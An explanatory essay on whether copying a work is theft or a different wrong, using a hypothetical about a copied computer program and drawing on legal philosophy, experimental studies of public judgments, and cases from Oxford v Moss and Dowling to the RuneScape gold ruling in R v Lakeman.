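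## The view that copying is wrong but is not theft

Buyers who resent Ben for not paying his share need not call him a thief. According to the fifth position, he wrongs Ada by copying her program but does not steal it, because she still has it.

### Theft as a zero-sum game

The American law professor Stuart Green has developed this position furthest, in his book *Thirteen Ways to Steal a Bicycle* (2012) and a New York Times essay, *When Stealing Isn't Stealing* (2012). The essay begins with Caveman Bob stealing Caveman Joe's club, which leaves Bob with the club and Joe without it. Green calls this a zero-sum game, in which the victim loses whatever the thief gains. Industrial economies produced things that fit this pattern less well, such as train rides and gas for streetlights, and the law dealt with them piecemeal. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model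 laws, published a penal code that defined property as "anything of value". Green thinks lawyers who learned from this code found it easy to believe that illegal downloading was theft.

According to *In Defense of Specialized Theft Statutes* (Gray and Jones, 2013), Green's *13 Ways to Steal a Bicycle* limits theft to rivalrous things that can be bought and sold. Green contrasts two people who sneak into a lecture without paying. One takes a seat in a full hall that someone else would have paid for, while the other enters a half-empty hall and the speaker loses no money. Melissaris (2013), in a review of the book, quotes Green's reason for treating theft as the more serious wrong, which is that a thief denies the owner "the right to possess and make full use" of her property, as well as the right to exclude others. If Ben copies Ada's program and leaves the disk alone, he denies her only the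 right to exclude others.

Green's test is less clear if Ben copies the program and wipes the disk. A program is not rivalrous, which suggests that nobody can steal one. But Ben has gained the program and Ada has lost it, just as Joe lost his club, which suggests theft. Calling it theft fits Green's reasoning better, since Ada can no longer use the program. It implies that the test depends on whether the taking was zero-sum, whatever was taken.

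Some people argue that a copier steals the money he should have paid. Green replies that we usually can't know whether the copier would have bought the work, and that the argument is circular. The first reply does not apply to the eight copiers who would have bought Ada's program. The second does, because Ada never had their £50, and the question is whether keeping it counts as stealing.

Green also thinks that calling copying theft weakens the law. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Stuart Green on Property Law* (2012), he said that people obey the law mainly because they think it is right, and that many have lost respect for drug laws because they see nothing wrong with taking certain drugs. He would still protect authors and allow prosecutions in the worst cases, but for offences with other names, such as unauthorised use or misappropriation.

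Gray and Jones agree with much of Green's book but think his definition is too narrow. They would call any criminal interference with property rights theft if respect for those rights is central to an important social practice. They rely on Immanuel Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone took what belonged to others, there would be no ownership left for a thief to violate. Gray and Jones argue that online commerce now depends on rights beyond possession, so the law of theft should protect those rights too. But their definition also seems to cover arson, which criminally interferes with important property rights but is not theft.

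### "Piracy is theft"

The Federation Against Software Theft, a British trade body, first used the slogan "piracy is theft" in the 1980s. In the early 2000s the American film industry showed cinema audiences an advertisement that began "You wouldn't steal a car", said the same of handbags, mobile phones and DVDs, and concluded that downloading pirated films was stealing. Congress has also used the word, and Copyhype's *The Copyright Infringement Isn’t Theft Trope* (2011) cites the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 and a Digital Theft Deterrence Act of 1999. These acts strengthened copyright law but did not make copying a form of larceny.

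Green suggests that the entertainment industry stretched the word to suit itself. A reply in The Trichordist, a website that campaigns for artists, shows that the comparison is much older. Martin Luther warned in his 1541 German Bible that printers who reprinted it were committing "a downright public robbery". The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte wrote in 1793 that a reprinter was a thief, and a particularly bad one, because nobody can keep a published book under lock and key. A history of copyright from 1840 similarly argued that a householder might be careless enough to let a burglar in, but an author has to trust the public's honour.

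These examples show that the film studios did not invent the comparison. But most concern printers who sold copies for profit, and Luther complained that such printers deprived him and his own printers of "our work and expenses". He was not thinking of a reader who copied out a chapter for himself. The Trichordist accepts that few people would call free fan fiction theft, even where a court might find that it infringed copyright. It also argues from history that the law of theft can grow, since the common law did not treat taking a cat or dog as larceny until the early twentieth century. But a person whose dog has been taken no longer has the dog, so this change fits Green's account.

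Prosecutors have also used the slogan. In 2011 Carmen Ortiz, a federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, said that "stealing is stealing whether you use a computer command or a crowbar" when explaining the charges against Aaron Swartz, an activist accused of downloading more than four million academic articles from JSTOR, an online library. Gray and Jones reject her claim, even though they want a wider definition of theft than Green does. JSTOR still had every article, and its collection would have lost little value if Swartz had kept the files to himself, though a great deal if he had put them on a free website. Ben's private copy of the program differs from publishing it in the same way.

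If Ben is not a thief, we still need to explain what he did wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested several answers besides the comparison with trespass.

### Unfair free riding

The first answer is that Ben takes advantage of people who pay. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people limit their freedom under common rules, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. Someone who dodges the fare on a half-empty train costs the railway nothing, but he relies on other passengers' fares to keep the trains running.

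Suppose Ada's program cost £2,000 to write. Forty-two people bought it at £50 each, and another forty copied it. Split equally among all eighty-two users, the cost would have been about £24 each, so the buyers paid more than twice an equal share and the copiers paid nothing.

Robert Nozick objected to the duty of fair play with an example. Your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street with music and stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, because people cannot put you under an obligation simply by giving you something you did not ask for. This objection does not help Ben much, because he went looking for the program and could easily have done without it.

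Ben has a better answer if he would never have paid £50, because the buyers would then have paid just as much if he had not copied the program. About half of the thirty-two copiers like him value it at less than £24, so even an equal share of the cost would have put them off. A defender of fair play can say that exploiting other people's contributions is unfair even when it leaves them no worse off, as with the fare dodger. But someone who buys a second-hand novel also pays the author nothing, as do many library users, and few people think they are cheating. The obvious difference is that copyright law permits lending and resale but forbids copying. Whether Ben acts unfairly therefore depends on the rules, and the complaint against him is weaker if the rules are unfair, for example because copyright lasts too long.

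### Speaking in the author's name

In his 1785 essay on the unauthorised publication of books, Kant argued that an author keeps his thoughts however many people reprint them, and that someone who buys a book owns that copy and can normally do what he likes with it. He therefore looked for the wrong in what a publisher does on the author's behalf.

1. A book is a speech that its author makes to the public.
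2. A publisher delivers this speech in the author's name, and not in his own.
3. Nobody may conduct another person's business in that person's name without his authority.
4. An unauthorised publisher has no such authority.
5. He must therefore hand over his profits and make good the loss he has caused.

Kant did not extend this argument to works of art. He thought the lawful buyer of a picture could copy it and sell the copies without the artist's permission, because a picture is a thing, whereas a book is an act of speaking. He also allowed translations, since a translator speaks in different words.

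On this argument, Ben does nothing wrong if he keeps his copy to himself, because he is not addressing anyone. If he publishes the program, whether he does wrong depends on whether a program is a speech. Ada's customers buy her program because it does something useful, which makes it more like a tool than a book. Her source code is easier to describe as speech, since programmers write source code partly for other people to read.

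Even for a novel, it is odd to say that someone who uploads it speaks in the author's name. Readers do not think he represents her, any more than they think a library does. The Canadian legal scholar Abraham Drassinower avoids this problem by developing Kant's idea into the view that the copier forces the author to speak when she has not chosen to. This convincingly explains what is wrong with publishing somebody's diary or abandoned first draft. It is less convincing for a novel in the shops, because its author has already chosen to address anyone who cares to read her, and the uploader only adds to her audience. Her remaining complaint is that he did not pay her or ask her, which is again a matter of fairness or of her right to exclude.

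### Credit, integrity and personality

A third answer is that a copier can injure the author as a person. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that the law on unpublished letters and diaries protected an "inviolate personality" rather than property. The moral rights of continental European law rest on similar ideas, and they also let an author decide whether to release a work. In France these rights are permanent and authors cannot sell them. Since 1928 the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has recognised an author's right to claim authorship and to object to distortions that harm her reputation, even after she has sold the copyright.

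Authors seem to value their moral rights for more than money. When researchers tried to buy these rights from over 200 authors in 24 countries, most were unwilling to sell at all.

But a person can injure an author in this way without copying anything. In 1982 a Canadian court ordered a Toronto shopping centre to remove the Christmas ribbons it had tied around the necks of sixty sculpted geese, because the sculptor, Michael Snow, objected that the ribbons spoiled his work. The shopping centre owned the geese and had made no copies. And someone who shares an exact copy with the author's name on it does not distort the work or deny her credit. Ben injures Ada in this way if he passes the program off as his own or releases a broken version under her name. He may also injure her by publishing source code that she had chosen to keep private.

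English law gives Ada little help here, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 excludes computer programs from both the right to be named as author and the right to object to distortion. A poem may seem to express its author's personality more than accounting software does, but Guichardaz, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025), in *Personality, creativity and adherence to intellectual property*, found little sign that this difference affects how people behave. Their participants could steal creative works with varying amounts of "personality", and the amount affected the behaviour only of those who already strongly favoured intellectual property rights.

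### Confidences and promises

The last answer is that copying can betray a confidence or break a promise. In 1969 the English judge Robert Megarry set out the test for breach of confidence. The information must be confidential, the defendant must have received it in circumstances that gave him a duty to keep it secret, and he must have used it without permission. An employee who copied Ada's source code for a rival would meet this test.

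Ben is a stranger, and Ada confided nothing in him, but English law now covers him too. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that copying someone's confidential documents without authority can itself be a breach of confidence. Two brothers had copied private files that their sister's husband kept on a computer system he shared with them. The husband still had all his files, so the case closely resembles Ben's copying of Ada's disk.

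This wrong depends on secrecy, so it cannot explain why it is wrong to copy a song that anyone can hear on the radio. It also stops applying once the secret is out. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, partly because the book was already on sale around the world. Similarly, if Ben publishes Ada's source code, he seriously wrongs her, but a stranger who downloads it a year later betrays no confidence.

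Promises also cover a few cases in which the copier has promised nothing. Ben may be liable if he gets his copy from a customer who has made Ada a promise, because English courts have held since 1853 that someone who knowingly persuades another person to break a contract may have to pay damages. He would not be liable on this ground if the customer offered him the copy without his asking.

| | Copies the disk and leaves it | Copies it and wipes the original | Copies it and publishes it |
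|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair free riding | Yes, if he uses the program | Yes, but this misses the worst of it | Yes, and he helps others do the same |
| Speaking in Ada's name | No | No | Yes, if a program is a kind of speech |
| Injury to credit or integrity | Only if he claims to have written it | Only if he claims to have written it | If he removes her name, distorts the program or reveals private code |
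| Breach of confidence | Yes, for the source code | Yes, for the source code | Yes, and it destroys the secret |

Ben is hardest to blame if a customer who has made no promise offers him a copy, and he uses it at home, never denies that Ada wrote it, and would not have bought one anyway. Of the four answers, only free riding applies, and in its weakest form. Someone who still thinks he wrongs Ada probably believes that she owns the program and that he needed her permission.

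### How people judge copying

Green and the social psychologist Matthew Kugler tested Green's view of theft on 172 incoming law students at Rutgers University. The students compared ways of taking test-preparation material worth $50 without paying. According to Gray and Jones, 56% thought stealing a printed book was worse than downloading an electronic copy, 41% saw no difference and 3% thought the download was worse. The students also thought it was worse to sneak into a full lecture than a half-empty one, as Green's account predicts. But they judged the download worse than sneaking into the half-empty lecture, although neither leaves the owner with less, so they cannot have cared only about zero-sum loss.

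Green writes that ordinary people draw "a sharp moral distinction" between file-sharing and genuine theft. This overstates a result in which two students in five drew no distinction. Gray and Jones expected far more students to think downloading less serious, and suggest that lawsuits, new statutes and advertising have changed people's minds. They admit that they have no comparable earlier survey to prove it. Law students may also respect copyright more than most people do.

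Age and education may affect views of copying less than one would expect. *“Piracy is not theft!” Is it just students who think so?* (Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and colleagues, 2015) described different ways of getting a season of a television series without permission, and found that students and other people judged them by the same rules. *Online and physical appropriation* (Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and Hardy, 2020), a later experiment, found that people judged an act by the victim's actual loss, and especially by whether the victim lost a physical object. It made little difference whether the act took place online.

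According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn’t Steal a Car* (2026), the economists Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson ran a laboratory game in which players produced and traded two kinds of goods in a virtual world. Taking a "seed" left its owner without it, while taking a "disc" only made a copy. Players called taking seeds stealing and urged each other to stop. They never asked anyone to stop taking discs, and one player reasoned, "ok so disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies". The game marked each disc with its maker's colour, so nobody could take credit for another player's work.

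*Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Buchanan and Wilson in which players who had never had protection for their creations did not call copying theft. But when the researchers gave players protection and then withdrew it, one player told the others to stop reselling his colours or he would stop making them. He was objecting to their trade in his work, and his warning that it would leave nothing to copy is the argument for copyright as a bargain.

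*Intrinsic adherence to law* (Bechtold, Gertsch and Schonger, 2025) seems to conflict with these results. In its game, people could steal rivalrous or non-rivalrous goods without anyone being sure that they had. Participants respected both kinds of property equally, in their behaviour and in what they thought acceptable. In a separate survey, people found it more acceptable to steal a non-rivalrous good if the taker valued it at less than its price. They would presumably judge Ada's thirty-two copiers more kindly than the eight who would have paid. The game's results are compatible with the earlier ones if people can think copying is wrong without calling it theft.

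### Judgments about credit

People are much stricter about credit than about copying. According to Silver and Shaw's *No Harm, Still Foul*, six-year-olds already think that people own their ideas, and they dislike copycats. Adults condemn plagiarism even in some cases where it benefits the person whose idea it was. Children's dislike of copycats does not show that they believe in copyright, because a copycat usually gets credit for someone else's idea as well as using it.

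Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) argue in *The Property in Intellectual Property* that credit explains much of the gap between the law and popular morality. Credit is rivalrous in a way that ideas are not, since any recognition a plagiarist receives should have gone to someone else. They asked 1,355 American adults to each judge one of eight kinds of case, in versions about writing, music, art or mathematics. The table describes the writing versions, but its results combine all versions.

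| What someone does | Legal? | Judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a co-worker's plot as his own | Yes | 94% |
| Publishes a co-worker's finished story as his own | No | 95% |
| Publishes a forgotten dead author's novel as his own | Yes | 93% |
| Submits a story written by an AI as his own | Unclear | 86% |
| Pays someone to write a book and puts his own name on it | Yes | 85% |
| Uses a pen name to escape blame for a racist novel | Yes | 82% |
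| Uses a pen name for a kind and uplifting novel | Yes | 7% |
| Posts free fan fiction that credits the original author | No | 4% |

Neither the law nor the author's consent had much effect on these judgments. The ghostwriter agreed to the arrangement and the dead novelist could not suffer from it, so much of the objection must be that the false author deceives readers. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the real author is injured than they first appear. In a separate experiment, 163 people compared two plagiarists, and 72% thought the one who fooled a larger audience had acted worse.

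None of the cases is quite like Ben's. The plagiarists who published a co-worker's work had also abused his trust, and the fan-fiction writer added something of his own. Fast, Olson and Mandel (2016), in *Experimental Investigations on the Basis for Intellectual Property Rights*, come closer, because they found that people thought infringement more acceptable if the infringer acknowledged the original creator. In *Intuitive intellectual property law*, the same three researchers confirmed in a nationally representative American sample that the public tends to misunderstand what intellectual property law is for. One common mistake, which they call the "plagiarism fallacy", is to believe that it exists mainly to stop people from claiming others' work as their own. Someone who believes this could sincerely think Ben does nothing wrong by copying a program with Ada's name on it.

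### What these judgments are worth

Ordinary judgments are good evidence of what people mean by "theft". The experiments therefore count against the claim that copying is theft, though not decisively, since a large minority of Green's students treated downloading and stealing a book as equally bad. Ordinary judgments are weaker evidence about whether copying is wrong, because people may have poor reasons for judging it leniently.

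A study by Robert Eres, Pascal Molenberghs and colleagues suggests one such reason. According to Monash University's *The science behind piracy*, participants said they would be more likely to steal intangible things than physical ones, even allowing for price, difficulty and the risk of being caught. In a first brain-scanning experiment, people's brains worked harder to imagine intangible things than physical ones. In a second, volunteers imagined getting films, music, books and software legally or illegally. The lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area linked with guilt, responded more strongly when they imagined stealing physical things than intangible ones. Molenberghs concluded that people feel less guilty about copying because they find it hard to picture what they are taking.

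The scans are not strong evidence of guilt, since this part of the brain also responds to other things, such as unpleasant outcomes. But if Molenberghs is right, the leniency has nothing to do with whether the owner loses anything, and it gives us no reason to think copying is less wrong. If people are instead lenient because the victim has lost less, as the experiments by Krawczyk and colleagues suggest, they are basing their judgment on something that is relevant in most moral theories.

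Green's argument does not depend on ordinary people being right. He said in his interview that legislators should not simply take a poll, but that criminal law depends on public morality for support, so they should not use its harshest labels in ways that conflict with widely shared convictions. This is a sensible reason for caution, but those convictions can change. Fast and colleagues gave 572 adults different arguments about the basis of intellectual property rights and found that what people read could change their support for those rights. Melissaris complains that Green says little about how laws and institutions shaped his students' views. If Gray and Jones are right that lawsuits and statutes persuaded many of them that downloading is as bad as stealing a book, then public opinion about copying is partly a result of earlier legislation, which limits its value as a guide for legislators.

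## What courts have treated as stolen

Courts have nearly always held that someone who leaves a thing with its owner has not stolen it. People have still gone to prison for copying, but usually under laws that specifically forbid it. More recently, courts have also heard cases about digital things that a thief can take away from their owner, such as bitcoins and video game money.

### Exam questions and borrowed films

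In the 1970s Paul Moss, a civil engineering student at Liverpool University, got hold of an exam paper before the exam, read it and put it back. He had never meant to keep the paper, so the prosecution accused him of stealing the questions, which it called intangible property. A magistrate dismissed the case, and in 1978 three High Court judges agreed. *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (Press, 1978) reports that one of them said a layman would call what Moss did cheating, but that the criminal law did not cover it. The judges in *Oxford v Moss* (reported in 1979) reasoned that the paper's confidentiality was a right over property, not a right in property. The university could object to people reading the questions early, but it did not own the questions as it owned the paper.

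The Court of Appeal discussed the case in 2026 and found that the judges had said little about their reasons. It turned to Sir John Latham, an Australian chief justice, who denied in 1943 that secrecy can turn knowledge into property. He asked whether the knowledge would stop being property once its owner had told one other person, or two, or two hundred. His question is a problem for the view that a copier steals exclusivity, because many people can learn a secret before it stops being one, and no single copier clearly takes the exclusivity.

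In *R v Lloyd* (1985), the copiers did take something away, but only briefly. Over some months, Lloyd, the chief projectionist at a cinema, took films to two accomplices, who copied them before he returned them to the cinema. A jury convicted all three men of conspiracy to steal, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions.

The Theft Act treats some borrowing as theft, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, held that this applies only if the borrower means to return the thing with all its goodness gone. His example was a thief who, in 1851, took railway tickets, meaning to hand them back after the journeys. Someone who takes a torch battery and returns it flat is in the same position. According to the extract in e-lawresources' *R v Lloyd, Bhuee & Ali*, Lord Lane accepted that the copying had "grossly and adversely affected" the film owners' commercial interests. But the cinema could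 still show the films to paying audiences, so he did not think the films had lost any of their value. On this reasoning, copying that reduces the owners' sales does not deprive them of the films.

Lord Lane's test might have helped the prosecution of Moss. An exam paper that a candidate has read is a little like a used ticket, because it can no longer test him. The Court of Appeal mentions an "ingenious argument" from 1979 that Moss could have stolen the paper itself. The test helps Ada less. If Ben borrows her disk, copies it and returns it, her program runs as well as before and she can still sell it.

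English prosecutors could use other charges against film pirates, such as conspiracy to defraud. In *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner; Regina v Scott*, a 1974 case about pirate copies of films, the House of Lords held that this crime does not require lying to the victim. It is enough that people agree dishonestly to deprive him of something that is his "or to which he would be entitled", or to injure his proprietary right. Unlike the law of theft, this definition covers income that the victim has not yet received. But a conspiracy must involve at least two people, so the charge would not apply to Ben if he acted alone.

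Two weeks after *The Times* reported the *Lloyd* decision, Lord Lloyd of Hampstead told the House of Lords that film piracy was theft of intellectual property and that the law should treat it as such. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 13 May 1985 vol 463 cc891-3* (1985), the minister saw no need to change the Theft Act. Parliament had already raised the penalties for pirating films in 1983, and he recalled that piracy had since fallen by about 60%.

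Judges have sometimes talked about piracy as Lord Lloyd did. In the 1993 sentencing case *Regina v Carter*, one said that making and distributing pirate films is "in effect" stealing from the copyright owner. But the offence in that case was copyright infringement rather than theft, and the difference affects what the owner can claim. If a thief sells a bicycle, its owner may be able to claim the money as her own property. In 2013 the High Court held that a copyright owner has no such claim to money made from infringement.

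### Bootleg records and free software

American prosecutors tried to use the law on stolen goods against Paul Dowling, a collector of Elvis Presley recordings. From about 1976, he and a partner pressed records of unreleased material such as studio outtakes and concert tapes, and were eventually posting several hundred parcels a week. They never paid the owners of the copyrights in the songs. A judge convicted Dowling of copyright infringement and of sending stolen goods across state lines, an offence that Congress had extended from stolen cars to other property in 1934. The prosecutors argued that the records were stolen goods because they contained songs he had no right to sell, though they did not claim that he had stolen the records or the vinyl.

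In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that cases about stolen goods had always involved physically taking the goods. A copyright, he reasoned, is a set of limited rights, and an infringer does not take control of it, "nor does he wholly deprive its owner of its use". The word "wholly" leaves room for the view that an infringer deprives the owner of part of its value. Blackmun accepted that people might loosely describe infringement as taking something, but did not think that was enough for a criminal conviction.

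He also worried about where the prosecutors' argument would lead. *The Nation* magazine had infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from President Ford's unpublished memoirs. The government conceded that it could use the stolen-goods law to prosecute a magazine for this if the copies it sent across a state line were valuable enough. The argument would also have covered goods that infringed patents, although Congress had never made selling them a crime. Congress could set penalties for infringement directly and had done so cautiously, so the Court would not assume that it had also set them through a stolen-goods law that carried up to ten years in prison.

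*Dowling* interpreted one statute, but it soon affected others. In 1994 prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with conspiring to commit wire fraud. He ran an online bulletin board where people shared commercial software such as Excel and the game SimCity 2000, and prosecutors said this had cost software companies more than $1 million. They did not charge him with criminal copyright infringement because it then required a motive of commercial or financial gain, and LaMacchia made nothing from the board.

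In *U.S. v. LaMacchia* (1994), a federal district judge in Massachusetts relied on *Dowling* to dismiss the fraud charge. He reasoned that if copying were fraud, the many people who copied a single program for home use would be criminals too. He called LaMacchia's alleged conduct irresponsible at best and suggested that Congress could change copyright law to punish it.

In a footnote, he distinguished copying a work from obtaining the copyright itself, which he thought the fraud statutes would cover. Suppose Ben tricked Ada into signing over the copyright in her program, without copying any of the code. Ben could then sell licences and stop others from copying the program, and Ada no longer could. This would be much closer to stealing intellectual property than making a copy is.

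Congress changed the law in 1997. Marybeth Peters, the head of the Copyright Office, supported the change because people could escape punishment for deliberate and destructive piracy if they did it for reasons other than money (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*, 1997). Senator Orrin Hatch said the bill plugged the "LaMacchia Loophole" (Congressional Record, *No Electronic Theft (NET) Act*).

The U.S. *No Electronic Theft (NET) Act* (1997) made it a crime to deliberately copy or distribute works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days, whatever the motive. A first offender who makes at least ten copies worth $2,500 or more in total can get up to three years in prison. The word "theft" appears only in the Act's title. Because the threshold is based on retail value rather than lost sales, someone who deliberately downloads $1,200 worth of software commits a crime even if they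 would never have bought it.

### Goldman Sachs's source code

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system. In 2009 he accepted a job at more than $1 million a year with a start-up that wanted a working system within six months, though a team of programmers usually needs years to build one. On his last day at Goldman, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its secret source code to a server in Germany, and he later downloaded them at home. Goldman still had all its code, but a federal jury convicted him of transporting stolen goods and stealing a trade secret, and the judge sentenced him to just over eight years in prison.

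In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed both convictions. It followed *Dowling* and held that goods are stolen only if someone takes a tangible thing from the owner. Aleynikov had taken no paper or disk, only "purely intangible property embodied in a purely intangible format". In 1966 the same court had upheld convictions over photocopied papers describing how to make certain drugs, but it had suggested that memorising a secret formula and writing it down after crossing a state line would not break this law.

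This rule makes the crime depend on whether the owner loses a physical object, even a trivial one that has nothing to do with why the code was worth taking. Another federal court had held that taking any physical object along with the information is enough, even if the object would be worthless on its own. If Aleynikov had carried the code out on one of Goldman's memory sticks, he might have been guilty of transporting stolen goods, though Goldman's only additional loss would have been the memory stick.

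The trade secret conviction failed for a narrower reason. According to FindLaw's *US v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 did not apply because Goldman's system was neither produced for interstate or foreign commerce nor placed in it. Goldman used the system itself and did not license it to anyone. Later that year, Congress widened the Act to include products and services that a company only uses in commerce.

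The Economic Espionage Act punishes copying a trade secret even if the owner still has the original. The offence is headed "Theft of trade secrets", but the text covers copying, downloading and uploading as well as stealing. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to benefit from the secret, and that he intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. They need not prove that he meant to deprive the owner of the secret. Prosecutors have also used the Act in recent cases over AI companies' secrets.

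New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material in order to appropriate its use (MBHB, *New York v. Aleynikov*). A jury convicted him on this charge too. According to Orrick's *To Be or Not to Be* (2018), the trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought that code was not tangible until someone printed it and that prosecutors had not shown Aleynikov meant to deprive Goldman of it. An appeal court restored the verdict, finding that he meant to control the code permanently. Rich (2018) explains that the court looked at his plans for the copy and found no evidence that he intended to return it.

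Asking whether Aleynikov meant to return the code is odd, because Goldman, unlike the owner of a stolen bicycle, would have gained nothing from the return of another copy of its own code. In effect, the court asked whether the copier would keep the copy instead of whether the owner would lose the original. It could do this because the offence concerns the use of a secret, and Aleynikov could appropriate that use without taking away Goldman's.

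The state's highest court unanimously upheld the conviction in 2018. According to *Another Decision In Goldman Code Theft Case* (Waisnor, 2018), the court held that a person can intend to misappropriate source code even if the owner can still use the original. Under that test, Ben would commit the offence if he copied Ada's source code and meant to keep the copy, provided the code counted as secret scientific material.

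England has no general offence of stealing trade secrets. Macfarlanes' *Stop thief* points out that taking information from a computer for one's own gain looks like theft of "intangible property", but that *Oxford v Moss* rules this out for confidential information. In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposed making it a crime to use or disclose someone's trade secrets without consent, but Parliament did not create the offence. The National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets, but only where there is a link to a foreign power. In other cases, English prosecutors have to charge the copier with a different offence, such as unauthorised access to a computer.

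### Video files as property

New Zealand's Supreme Court went further and held that a computer file is property. During the 2011 Rugby World Cup, security cameras at a bar filmed an England player leaving with a woman who was not his wife. Dixon, who worked at the bar, got a receptionist to compile the footage on a computer, then transferred it to a memory stick. After failing to sell it to foreign media, he posted it online. Prosecutors charged him with dishonestly accessing a computer system and thereby obtaining property.

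New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that the files were only information. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, reasoning that the files could be identified, had a value, could be transferred, and were physically present on whatever medium stored them.

Several academics, including Low and Llewellyn, criticised the Supreme Court for treating digital information as if it were a tangible thing. The English Court of Appeal saw some force in the criticism and did not rely on the decision. The Supreme Court's reasons also seem too broad, because they would apply to exam questions. Exam questions can be identified, someone might pay for them, one student can pass them to another, and they are physically present as ink on the paper. If this were enough, Moss would have taken property.

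*Dixon* is also weaker support for the view that copying is theft than it first appears, because the offence required Dixon to obtain property but did not require the bar to lose any. Even if an English court treated Ada's program as property, the prosecution would still have to prove that Ben meant to deprive her of it permanently.

### How a ledger makes a digital thing rivalrous

Courts have had less difficulty with ledger assets, such as a bitcoin or a game coin. A record tracks who holds each one, so transferring it to one person takes it from another. If people used ordinary files as money, Ada could pay Ben with a coin file, keep a copy and pay Cara with the copy, and people would soon stop accepting the coins.

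The solution is to track coins in a ledger, a list of how many each person has, instead of treating the file as the coin. Whoever keeps the ledger accepts a payment only if the payer has enough coins. Once Ada has paid Ben her only coin, her balance is zero, so her payment to Cara will fail however many files she has copied. Banks stop their customers from spending the same money twice in much the same way.

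The company that runs an online game keeps the ledger on its own servers. Bitcoin has no company in charge, so thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger and follow shared rules for updating it.

1. The payer signs the payment with a private key, a secret number that only she should know.
2. Other computers check the signature, and check that she has not already spent the coin.
3. Some of these computers gather new payments into a block, which includes a kind of digital fingerprint of the previous block.
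4. Adding a block to the chain takes a great deal of computing work, and everyone accepts the valid chain that took the most work to build.

If Ada signs two payments with the same coin, only one can enter the accepted chain. To undo that payment later, she would have to redo the work for the block containing it and every block after it, and overtake the rest of the network as it kept adding new ones.

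Anyone can copy the whole public Bitcoin ledger, but doing so does not give them any bitcoins. The Court of Appeal quoted the Law Commission's comparison with banknotes. Every note has a serial number, but copying the number does not give the copier any money. Even recreating the whole network would only create a second network with separate coins.

Copying a private key is more dangerous because a thief can use the copy to deprive the owner of the coin. If Ben copies Ada's key, she still has the key and the coin and has lost only exclusive control, since either of them can now spend it. If Ben then sends the coin to himself, Ada's key can no longer spend it.

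### The gold pieces in RuneScape

Old School RuneScape is an online fantasy game that often has more than 100,000 people playing at once. Players earn gold pieces by doing tasks such as mining and woodcutting, and can spend them on equipment or transfer them to one another. Jagex, which runs the game, forbids players to sell gold for real money, but many websites trade it anyway.

Andrew Lakeman worked for Jagex as a content developer. Prosecutors allege that in 2018 he got into 68 players' accounts, by hacking or using colleagues' login details, and took about 705 billion gold pieces. They say he sold the gold, which had a trading value of £543,123, for bitcoin and ordinary money.

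Before trial, his lawyers argued that gold pieces were not property, and the Crown Court judge agreed. He accepted that the gold met the usual civil law test, because it was definable, identifiable by other people, capable of passing to them, and reasonably stable. But he thought property also had to be rivalrous. One gold piece was the same as any other and the supply was infinite, so new players could grow rich without taking anything from existing ones. He concluded that the gold was more like pure information.

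The Court of Appeal overturned the trial judge's ruling in January 2026. The judges reasoned that paper clips are also identical to one another, and manufacturers can go on making them indefinitely, yet each paper clip is property. Once a player has spent or transferred a gold piece, nobody else can spend the one he had, even though other players can earn more. The trial judge had in effect asked whether gold pieces were scarce in general, when he should have asked whether two players could use the same ones.

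The judges distinguished the rivalrous gold from the non-rivalrous data that represents it (paragraph 31). In theory someone could copy the code to another computer, but the copy would not represent anything of value there. The working gold piece that a player controls is what has value. Lakeman's lawyer pointed out that nothing moves when one player transfers gold to another, because Jagex's server deletes one piece of code and writes a new one. The judges thought this made no difference, since something similar happens when people transfer bitcoins.

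If Ben copied Ada's program and wiped the original, he would move it in a similar way, but the court's reasoning does not settle whether this would be theft. The judges could treat the gold as distinct from its code, whereas Ada's program consists of code. They thought that any value in data as such depends on intellectual property protection.

The judges also gave "property" in the Theft Act a wide meaning, covering anything that people would normally describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason to leave it out. This gives trade bodies limited help, even though many people do say that pirates steal films, because the judges excluded pure information and doubted, at paragraph 49, that intellectual property can be stolen. They explained that copyright law has its own definitions of infringement and its own criminal offences, which was also part of Blackmun's reasoning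 in *Dowling*.

Lakeman then tried to appeal to the UK Supreme Court in *R v Lakeman* (2026). Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* reports that the court refused him permission, so the Court of Appeal's decision stands. It establishes that a person can steal gold pieces, but not that Lakeman did.

### Other courts and new statutes

The Dutch Supreme Court had already reached a similar result about the same game in 2012. Two attackers had used violence and threats to make a 13-year-old boy transfer a virtual amulet and mask from his RuneScape account to one of theirs. The court upheld a conviction for theft. It held that the items could be stolen, even though they were virtual and Jagex still owned them, because the boy had possessed them and they had value inside and outside the game. An older decision that electricity can be stolen influenced the judges. The English judges gave the case limited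 weight because it applied a different law in a different language, but they thought it would be surprising if a similar attack in England were not robbery.

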